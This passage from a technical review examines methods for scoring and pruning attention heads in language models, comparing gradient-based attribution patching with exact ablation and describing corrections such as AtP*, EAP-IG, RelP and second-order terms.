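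The drop from 70% in OPT-66B to 12% here may mean that newer models use their heads more fully, but the models also differ in size and architecture, and the tests differ in their scores and most of all in their tasks. Liu and Liu's WinoGrande and GSM8K results are better evidence because they come from one model with the same heads removed, and they suggest that the task accounts for much of the gap. All these recent tests used models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't settle how many heads much larger models can lose before performance drops sharply.

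### Pruning weights instead of heads

One response to the cliff is to keep every head and delete individual weights inside it. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, call their version Causal Attribution Pruning. It zero-ablates each head on a few hundred reasoning problems and records the rise in loss. To limit the influence of a few extreme examples, it splits the problems into three or five subsets and takes the median. It then converts the results to factors between 1 and 10 and scores each weight by

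$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot I(h),$$

where $h$ is the head to which the weight belongs. Weights in the feed-forward layers get the average factor of the heads in their layer. The method sets the lowest-scoring weights in the whole model to zero. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head therefore outranks a weight of 0.1 in the least important one.

Sheth and colleagues compare Causal Attribution Pruning only with Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. With 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights removed, Causal Attribution Pruning scored 70.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, against Wanda's 43.9%. It scored lower than Wanda on GSM8K, 65.4% against 72.1%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other whether 10% or 20% of the weights were removed.

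Some of these scores are hard to believe as measures of the damage pruning does. Llama pruned with Wanda scored 59.5% on GSM8K with 10% of its weights removed and 72.1% with 20% removed. Mistral scored 34.2% on ARC-Challenge after Causal Attribution Pruning removed 10% of its weights, but 52.6% after it removed half. Pruning more shouldn't raise accuracy that much, so the scores may partly reflect something else, such as whether the answer appears in the expected format. The 27-point advantage on ARC-Challenge therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

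The comparison also lacks a control for the head scores. Setting every factor to 1 would reduce the method to pruning by weight size, and the difference in results would show how much the ablations contribute. Replacing the ablations with mask gradients, which take less compute, would show whether the gradients are good enough. Sheth and colleagues tried removing whole heads by their causal scores and found it brittle, because performance dropped sharply once a few important heads were removed by mistake. They give no figures for this drop, but it is consistent with the cliff.

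### When pruning saves time

Multiplying a head's output by zero doesn't make the model faster. The software still computes the queries, keys, values and attention weights, and then throws the result away. To save time, one has to cut the head's slices out of the weight matrices so that the matrices become smaller. Michel and colleagues did this to half of BERT's heads and measured the speed on two machines with consumer graphics cards:

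| Texts processed at once | Intact (texts per second) | Half the heads removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 114.0 | 134.0 | 17.5% |
| 64 | 124.7 | 146.6 | 17.5% |

Small batches leave much of a graphics card idle, so doing less arithmetic hardly speeds up the model. Even with large batches the speedup is modest, because attention holds only about a third of the parameters in these models. For the same reason, removing 117 of BERT's 144 heads with Greedy-Gnorm reduced the model's size by only 22.5%.

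Attention takes a larger share of the processing time on long texts, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. Liu and Liu skipped attention in 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which cut processing time by 16.7% for 65,536 tokens but only by about 4% for 1,024. Deleting scattered heads instead of whole layers of attention saves less in a model with grouped-query attention, because the shared keys and values remain. Mishra does not report any speed measurements.

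Deleting individual weights currently saves the least time, because the zeros are scattered through matrices of the original size. Sheth and colleagues note that hardware and software support for skipping these zeros is still maturing.

### A good curve says little about the top of the ranking

Suppose BERT can lose the 58 lowest-ranked of its 144 heads without harm. That result depends only on which 58 heads were removed. Shuffling the other 86 in the ranking would leave the performance curve up to that point unchanged. A flat curve is therefore evidence that the heads at the bottom of the ranking are safe to delete, which is what an engineer needs, but it is not evidence that the top-ranked head matters more than the fiftieth.

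Even for the lowest-scoring heads, a flat curve means little unless it is compared with pruning in a random order, and the early curves of Michel and colleagues lack that comparison. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) included a random baseline in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They iteratively pruned BERT's heads and feed-forward layers by the mask gradient, stopping before performance fell below 90% of the original. They then restored the remaining parts to their state before fine-tuning and retrained them on the task. After this retraining, random selections of the same size mostly did as well as the scored ones. Most of these subnetworks contained over half of the full model, so a random selection would include many of the useful parts.

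The surviving heads also varied between training runs. Across five runs that differed only in the random starting point of the final classifier, agreement on which heads survived was between 0.15 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prasanna and colleagues explain this variation by noting that most heads score low at any step, and one could prune any of them "with about equal success".

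Without retraining, the choice of heads matters much more. Unretrained subnetworks selected by mask gradient clearly outperformed those drawn from the discarded parts. More recently, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) studied models that generate text, selecting heads with trained gates instead of gradient scores and including a random control of the same size. Random removal reduced GPT-2 XL's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, from 0.61 to 0.20. Retraining can therefore hide a bad selection, so a curve measured after retraining is a weak test of the scores.

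A random control tests the bottom of the list, and removing the highest-scoring heads first tests the top. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, ran both. They ranked the heads of two multilingual models by summed absolute gradients, removed up to 12 of the 144, fine-tuned after each removal and kept the best result. Removing the lowest-ranked heads improved part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 88 of 96 comparisons. Some of that gain may come from picking the best of up to 12 attempts, but the controls for multilingual BERT had the same advantage. Averaging the published results for models with English as the source language gives these changes in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100:

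| Heads removed | Finding names (16 comparisons) | Part-of-speech tagging (15 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked | +0.86 | +0.31 |
| Random | −1.10 | −0.32 |
| Highest-ranked | −1.16 | −0.42 |

The second column leaves out one extreme case, transfer from English to Japanese, where removing the highest-ranked heads lowered the score by 22.29 points and removing random ones lowered it by 1.23. Ma and colleagues take the controls as confirmation that the ranking is correct. The controls do support the bottom of the ranking, since removing the lowest-ranked heads gave better results than removing random ones. But apart from the Japanese case, removing the highest-ranked heads did barely more harm than removing random ones. This doesn't prove that the top of the ranking was wrong, because there was only one random draw and fine-tuning may have repaired much of the damage. Still, the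 improvement from pruning the lowest-ranked heads can't be used to show that the top was right.

Reversed pruning without retraining gives stronger evidence. For example, Hao and colleagues saw BERT's performance collapse after they removed the top two heads in every layer. But the collapse shows only that those 24 heads included something essential. One vital head could be enough to cause it, even if the scores misranked the other 23.

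## Do the scores agree with ablation and patching?

To check whether the top-ranked head really has the largest effect, researchers have to intervene on each head separately and compare the effects with the gradient scores, because a pruning curve can't show this. They have done so mostly for attribution patching, which is closely related to the mask-gradient score. In most of the models they tested, attribution patching found the heads with the largest effects, at least after averaging over many prompts. It ranked the remaining heads much less reliably, and in a few models it hardly agreed with the interventions at all.

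### Attribution patching and the mask derivative

Let $M$ be the output of interest, such as a logit difference. Let $a$ be a head's output on one prompt and $a'$ its replacement, usually the same head's output on a contrasting prompt. Activation patching runs the model with the replacement in place and measures

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

Attribution patching estimates this from the slope of $M$ at $a$:

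$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)^\top\, \nabla_a M.$$

Now let the replacement be zero. The estimate becomes $-a^\top \nabla_a M$, and the product $a^\top \nabla_a M$ is the derivative of $M$ with respect to the head's mask variable. If $M$ is the loss, then

$$\hat\Delta = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}.$$

Zhang, Zheng and Wang add $t(a' - a)$ to the component's output $a$ and differentiate at $t = 0$. With $a' = 0$, the output becomes $(1-t)\,a$, so the mask is $1 - t$ and the derivative with respect to $t$ is minus the derivative with respect to the mask.

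The mask-gradient score therefore differs from ordinary attribution patching in two ways. It replaces the head's output with zero instead of its value on another prompt, and it takes absolute values before averaging. The absolute values can make the score disagree with ablation even if the gradient is perfectly accurate. Suppose it predicts the exact rise in loss from removing each of three heads on two inputs:

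| Head | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average rise in loss | Mask-gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head B helps on one input and hurts equally on the other. These effects cancel in ablation's signed average, which ranks the head last, but not in the score's absolute average, which ranks it first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, although every individual estimate is correct. A fair test of the gradient should compare absolute averages with absolute averages, or signed with signed. Signed averages measure whether the task as a whole would suffer without the head, while absolute averages measure whether the head does much on individual inputs.

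### One model with 5,120 heads

Pinier and colleagues ran the largest head-by-head comparison, on Llama-3.1-70B, using sequences such as AAABAAA. They corrupted each prompt by redrawing some symbols at random, which destroyed the pattern but kept the vocabulary and layout. They then replaced one head's output with its average over the clean prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Attribution patching estimated the same quantity from gradients. Both measures kept the sign of the change.

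As the opening section mentioned, the Pearson correlation was 0.983 and the Spearman correlation 0.60. The overlap between the top of the two lists stayed high as the lists grew:

| Length of list | Overlap | Heads shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 91% | about 136 | 4.4 |

The top 150 are only 3% of the model's heads, so the Spearman correlation mostly describes the other 97%.

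Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable, and that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy in others. Although they gave this warning, they ranked the heads of 16 further models with attribution patching alone, because exact patching would have taken too long. They also tested the rankings by zero-ablating heads from the top down. Averaged over all 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. In every model, the ranked order did more damage than the random one over the first 30% of heads removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 heads in patching order lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, which is chance level for the four options.

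This is good evidence for the top of the ranking because the scores came from corrupted prompts with open-ended answers, while the ablations used intact prompts with multiple-choice answers. A score that only fitted the details of one set-up would probably not have carried over to the other. However, the random sets were matched to the ranked ones in size but not in how they were spread across layers, so part of the gap could reflect which layers lost heads. The ablations also removed heads in growing groups, so they can't confirm the rank of any single head.

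### Single prompts against averages

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching on three tasks, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The first uses the John-and-Mary sentences. The second, Greater-Than, tests whether the model continues a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The third tests factual recall. They corrupted the John-and-Mary prompts by swapping the names, and the prompts for the other two tasks by replacing one token with a random one.

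The table shows how well the two methods agreed. The Kendall correlation and the last column compare rankings based on each head's average absolute score over all prompts. The two middle columns show the overlap between the rankings on each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The last column follows from the paper's NDCG scores, which measure how many of the true top heads a ranking recovers and how high it places them.

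| Model and task | Kendall | Top 5 shared, single prompts | Top 10 shared, single prompts | Top 10 shared, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.57 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 0.69 | 70.1% | 51.7% | 9 of 10 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 0.35 | 81.6% | 69.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 0.58 | 76.0% | 63.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.65 | 86.8% | 87.8% | 10 of 10 |
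| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.72 | 47.3% | 49.3% | 7 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 0.41 | 77.6% | 86.2% | 9 of 10 |

Gradient scores can correlate well with exact patching over all heads and still miss the most important ones. Gemma-2-2B on facts has the highest Kendall correlation in the table but by far the lowest top-5 overlap. Pythia-410M on names has the lowest correlation, yet on a typical prompt four of the top five heads by gradient score are also in the top five by exact patching. The overlap is therefore much more useful than the correlation for finding the important heads.

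Averaging over prompts makes the gradient ranking much more accurate. On single Greater-Than prompts, GPT-2's gradient ranking recovers only about half of the true top 10 and 49.1% of the top 20. After averaging, it recovers nine of the top 10 and 18 of the top 20. This makes sense because heads that matter on many prompts keep high average scores, while a head that the gradient overrated on one prompt drops in the ranking. An explanation of a single output, such as an attribution tree, can't benefit from this averaging. On factual prompts, the overlap for a single prompt was below 50% in all three models that Zhang and Wang tested this way. The random replacement token may partly explain the low overlap, because it can change the prompt in ways unrelated to the fact being tested.

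Averaged rankings can still miss an important head. Head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) in GPT-2 small is a known part of the circuit for the names task. On 50 prompts of that task, exact patching measured its effect as 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small, and ranked it 27th, so researchers who followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed it. In the table, the gradient method recovers all ten top heads on the same model and task, so Zhang and Wang probably combined the prompts differently in the two analyses. If so, whether the method misses L4H11 depends partly on how the prompts are averaged.

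The estimated sizes of the largest effects are less trustworthy than their order. Zhang and Wang tested five models under token replacement, and the median relative error was 4% to 7% in four of them. In the fifth, Pythia-1B, it was 42.6%, which they call an outlier because the replacements changed the activations unusually strongly. On the names task, the average error for the five most important heads was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects. On the facts task, it was 42% to 69%. Apart from the outlier, most estimates are close, but the errors are large for the few heads that matter most to interpretability researchers. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found a similar concentration of error in a small example on GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total.

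They also found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign across prompts, so averaging can't remove it. Averaged scores can rank the right heads highest and still misstate their effects by a large factor. A claim such as "this head accounts for a third of the effect" therefore needs support from exact patching.

### The mask-gradient score and AttAttr

None of these experiments tested the absolute mask-gradient score. No published work appears to compare that score, or AttAttr, with head-by-head ablation in any language model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the score. *HICD* (2025), a method for reducing hallucinations, defines a head's importance as an average absolute gradient and cites Michel and colleagues for it. As written, its formula leaves out the head's output, as does the one Do and colleagues used for Konkani, so results for attribution patching don't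 apply to it.

For the original score, two of Zhang and Wang's results come close to a direct test. Their Kendall correlations are for absolute scores averaged over prompts, which is how $I_h$ treats its derivatives, although the replacement came from another prompt. In a separate check they used zero as the replacement, which makes attribution patching equal to the mask derivative up to sign. The median relative errors were:

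| Model and task | Zero replacement | Replacement from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2% | 17.0% |

For a typical head on a typical prompt, the mask derivative predicts the effect of zero ablation to within 10% to 20%. For most heads, $I_h$ is therefore a reasonable estimate of the average absolute effect of removal. The gradient approximation is usually a little less accurate for zero ablation than for patching from another prompt, perhaps because zero is often further from the head's actual output. But the median error doesn't reflect the worst cases, which in these models tend to be the heads with the largest effects.

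The evidence on AttAttr is thinner. The most similar method tested is the plain attention-weight gradient, which Maka and colleagues used to predict the effect of forcing a head to put 99% of its attention on a relation, such as the link from a pronoun to its noun. They counted a head-relation pair as helpful if forcing the attention clearly improved the model's choice between a right and a wrong translation. They measured the gradient's ranking of the pairs by average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful pairs come first and roughly equals the share of helpful pairs if the order is random.

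Gradients on attention weights can predict the results of an intervention moderately well, but only with a suitable loss. Across seven combinations of model and task, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 with a loss that compares the right word with the wrong ones and ignores examples where the model already prefers the right word by a set margin. With the ordinary log loss of the right word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of the seven.

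This is little evidence of how AttAttr would compare with ablation, since raising attention to 99% is almost the opposite of removing a head. Even when both methods work as intended, AttAttr should disagree with single-head ablation about two heads in the same layer that can each compensate for the other's removal, because only AttAttr assigns them any importance. A useful test would ablate such heads both individually and together.

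### Whole layers and single connections

Other studies have checked attribution patching on larger or smaller parts of a model than a head. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used 100 pairs of prompts from the names task and patched each layer's attention output as a whole. These are the Pearson correlations between the gradient estimates and exact patching:

| Model | Correlation for attention outputs |
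|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 |

Model size alone is a poor guide to whether the method will work. Within each family the largest model has the lowest correlation, but Gemma2-2B has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-2 large and a correlation twice as high. The head-by-head correlation in Llama-3.1-70B was also higher than any figure in the table.

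These correlations are for whole layers, and those for individual heads could be higher or lower. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.5 and 0.1 that add up, and the gradient estimates 0.3 for each. The estimate for the layer is exactly right but misses the difference between the heads. Layer estimates can also be less accurate than head estimates, because replacing a whole layer's attention output is a bigger change than replacing one head's, and a straight-line estimate usually gets worse as the change gets bigger. The low figures for GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B are a reason to check those models head by head, but they don't show that the head rankings are wrong.

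*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the study of robot-control models, also worked with whole layers. It changed the robot's instruction and patched the attention outputs in the part of the model that produces movements. In GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.972 with exact patching. In π0.5, the Spearman correlation was 0.097 and the Pearson correlation was 0.089, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

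Much of the failure in π0.5 came from instructions in which "left" had been changed to "right" or "up" to "down". In four layers, exact patching found effects between −0.05 and −0.35, while the gradient estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, which is far too small and has the wrong sign. Without the directional instructions, the Spearman correlation rose to 0.25, which is still weak. Both models performed the same tasks and were scored by the same method, so nobody could have predicted this failure from the other model's good result.

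Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored single connections, such as the link from one head's output to another head's input. They compared gradient estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The $R^2$ was only 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so the gradient overstated the typical effect by a factor of about two. For L4H11 and the layers of π0.5, the gradient understated the effect. Since the errors go in both directions, multiplying every estimate by the same factor won't fix them.

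Syed and colleagues nevertheless report that the gradient method outperformed ACDC, a search based on exact patching. They kept the connections with the largest absolute scores and counted how many belonged to circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. By this measure, the gradient method was the best on two of three tasks. A method can estimate most effects inaccurately and still rank the important connections above the unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, so the result supports using gradients for a first selection more than it supports the scores themselves. Running ACDC on the connections that the gradient method had selected improved the result further.

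### Checking a new model

Agreement varies between models, and even between tasks on the same model, as Gemma-2-2B's results on names and facts show. The scores therefore need to be checked on the model and task being studied, even if a published study found a high correlation.

The usual check is to compute gradient scores for every head and then patch or ablate the highest-ranked ones exactly. This finds heads whose gradient scores are too high, but misses underrated heads that rank too low to be tested. The study of robot models used gradient results to choose which layers to patch exactly, so it may have left out layers that the gradient had wrongly scored near zero. In GPT-2, exact tests of the top 26 heads would have corrected all 26 scores but missed L4H11.

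Testing a small random sample of lower-ranked heads can give a fair idea of the typical error among them, but it can't rule out that a few of them matter a great deal. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and a researcher tests the top 50 and a random 50 of the other 974. If one important head is among those 974, the random sample has a 5% chance of including it. If there are ten, the chance of including at least one is about 41%.

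The safer check is to ablate every head on a small number of prompts. For 1,024 heads and 20 prompts, this takes about 20,500 forward passes, which is practical for a model of 8 billion parameters. It shows how much the two rankings overlap at the top, how large the typical error is, and which heads' gradient scores are badly wrong on those prompts. If the agreement is good, gradients can then be used to score heads on the thousands of prompts for which exact ablation would take too long.

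## Why do gradient scores miss important heads, and what corrects them?

A gradient score estimates the effect of changing a head's output by extending the slope at one point in a straight line to the new output. It misses an important head when the slope is almost flat at the start but the result changes a lot further along. This can happen because a later head's softmax is saturated, because two effects of the same head nearly cancel, or because the network after the head responds nonlinearly. Most corrections need only a few extra passes, but for attention heads some take more computation than patching every head exactly. The corrections also don't all estimate the same quantity.

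### Saturated attention

Some heads matter mainly because they steer a later head's attention. Let $a$ be the later head's score for one token, and let $c$ stand for the combined scores of all the others. If only $a$ changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, and the attention weight $p$ and its slope are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-c)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{da} = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.999$ the slope is about 0.001. Suppose an earlier head contributes 8 to the score and patching removes it. Then $a - c$ falls from 6.9 to −1.1, and the weight drops from 0.999 to 0.251, a change of −0.748. Multiplying the slope by −8 gives an estimate of −0.008, which is about 94 times too small.

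Taking the gradient on the other prompt doesn't solve the problem. At $p = 0.251$ the slope is 0.188, which predicts a change of 1.5. This is twice the true change, and an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found many such errors in Pythia-12B on a prompt about cities and countries. The components that attribution patching missed were often queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight. Saturation mostly hides heads that work through other heads, because a head's direct effect on the output doesn't depend on any later softmax.

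### Effects that cancel

A head changes the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 90% too low.

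The absolute value in the mask-gradient score doesn't help here, because this cancellation happens within one text.

Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation between direct and indirect effects in three neurons of Pythia-12B that attribution patching had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, whereas the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this cancellation can't explain its low score, though indirect effects along different routes could still have cancelled each other. Errors from cancellation depend heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces them.

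### Curvature after the head

A head's output simply adds to the residual stream, so there is no curvature at the head itself. The curvature comes from the normalisation, softmax and feed-forward layers that follow. Zhang and Wang measure it with a Taylor expansion. Let $M$ be the output of interest, $a$ the head's output and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla_a M \cdot \delta}_{\hat\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi,$$

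where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the head's output, taken through the whole rest of the network. Attribution patching keeps only $\hat\Delta$, so its error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi.$$

If $H$ changes by at most $L_3\, t\,\|\delta\|$ over a fraction $t$ of the path, the remainder satisfies

$$|\Phi| \le L_3\|\delta\|^3 \int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{L_3\|\delta\|^3}{6}.$$

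For small changes, the quadratic term is therefore most of the error. Zhang and Wang add it to the estimate, and they divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta, \qquad \tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

For a head with slope 0.2, curvature 1 and a step of 1, the first-order estimate is 0.2. The quadratic term is ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, so the corrected estimate is 0.7 and the reliability score is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A score far below 1 means the first-order estimate is probably close. Here, the quadratic term is 2.5 times as large as the first-order estimate, so it would reverse the estimate's sign if the two had opposite signs. For zero ablation, $\delta$ is minus the head's output, and the quadratic term is half the second derivative with respect to the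 mask variable.

Curvature should distort gradient scores more for early heads because more layers follow them. Zhang and Wang's results for GPT-2 fit this, with a median $L_3$ estimate of 0.065 for heads in the first layer and 0.0001 for heads in the last. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so depth alone doesn't predict which heads will get gradient scores that are too low.

Saturation is an extreme case of curvature, and it shows the limits of a single correction. The second derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, or about −0.001 at $p = 0.999$. For the step of −8 in the earlier example, these are the estimated changes in attention weight:

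| Estimate | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Slope only | −0.008 |
| Slope and curvature, one step | −0.040 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps of −1.6 | −0.784 |
| True change | −0.748 |

The reliability score at the starting point is about 4, a clear sign that the gradient estimate is unreliable. But the corrected estimate is still far too small, because the curvature there, like the slope, is close to zero. Splitting the path into five steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each step brings the estimate within 5% of the true value.

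### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax and dropping layers

AtP\*, the method that Kramár and colleagues propose, makes two changes to attribution patching. To handle saturation, it recomputes the softmax instead of using its slope. For a head's queries, the program

1. runs the second prompt and stores the head's queries,
2. runs the original prompt and stores the keys and attention weights,
3. combines the stored queries with the original keys to get new attention weights,
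4. multiplies the change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights.

In the saturated example, step 3 gives the true change of −0.748 directly, and the gradient still approximates only the effect of the later layers. The procedure for keys is similar, and the two procedures together take less computation than two forward passes.

However, this corrects the scores of queries and keys, but not those of head outputs. In the example, the gradient used to score the earlier head's output still passes through the later head's softmax and is still about 94 times too small. The corrected query score shows that the later head's query matters, but not which earlier head put the information there.

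The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, recomputes every score, and does the same for each of the $L$ layers in turn. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by $L - 1$, since dropping a head's own layer always gives zero. Suppose one later layer carries the whole indirect effect in the cancellation example. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, and dropping any unrelated layer leaves 0.01. In a model with 12 layers, the score is

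$$\frac{1.00 + 10 \times 0.01}{11} = 0.10.$$

That matches the true effect only by luck, since the same calculation gives 0.042 for 32 layers. GradDrop makes the score large enough that a researcher is less likely to overlook the head, but it doesn't recover the size of the effect. It takes $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if it reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues recommend both changes for a single pair of prompts, but only the softmax fix for attention components averaged over many pairs, where cancellation is less of a problem. To check for important components that the scores may have missed, they patch random subsets of components together and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. Every run gives information about every component, so this is much more efficient than testing a random sample of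 low-ranked heads one at a time. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top of the list. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, which isn't true when heads back each other up.

### Integrating along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply integrated gradients to edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

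$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\bigr)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $L$ is the loss. The method blends the embeddings in $m$ steps, runs the model on each blend, averages the gradients at the input of $v$, and multiplies that average by the difference in the output of $u$. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes six forward and five backward passes for all edges together. Exact patching would need one run per edge, or 32,491 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small.

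Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its original one. Plain attribution patching can't use this loss because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. On a blended prompt, the gradient is generally not zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested the scores by building circuits, which are small sets of edges, and corrupting everything outside them. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, though circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. More recently, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for example, uses EAP-IG to avoid saturation when looking for the connections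 that make models overconfident in their answers.

EAP-IG changes the whole input at once, so its score doesn't converge to the effect of patching one component, however many steps it uses. Integrating along a separate path for each head would give that effect exactly, but with ten steps on Llama-3.1-8B this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one GPU, far longer than exact patching.

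### RelP: changing the backward pass

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, still multiplies the change in a component's output by a vector that comes from one backward pass. But this vector is no longer the gradient. It holds coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a prediction back through a network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. In practice, the program treats parts of the calculation as constants during the backward pass:

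- In normalisation layers, it holds the divisor constant.
- For an activation function of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, such as GELU, it holds $\Phi(x)$ constant.
- Where a feed-forward layer multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient.

At $x = -0.75$, GELU is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0008. Moving $x$ to 0 raises the output from −0.170 to 0, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.0006. The second rule uses the constant $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ as the slope instead, which gives the correct rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.170. This rule is exact for any move to zero, but it is only an approximation for moves to other values and can be less accurate than the gradient.

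RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. On the John-and-Mary prompts, it raised the correlation with exact patching of whole attention layers from 0.46 to 0.97 in GPT-2 large and from 0.40 to 0.57 in Qwen2-7B. It made little difference in the other six models, where attribution patching already worked well, and was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. The biggest improvement was in feed-forward layers, where the correlation in GPT-2 large rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

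Relevance propagation also has a rule that holds attention weights constant. That rule would stop any effect from passing through a later head's queries and keys, so it would remove the saturated route instead of correcting it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use the rule in these experiments, and without it RelP does nothing about a saturated softmax.

### How much the second-order correction helps

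Zhang and Wang tested their correction on 14 combinations of model and task, using the same three tasks as before. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients refers to the compute-heavy version with a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
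|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
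| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

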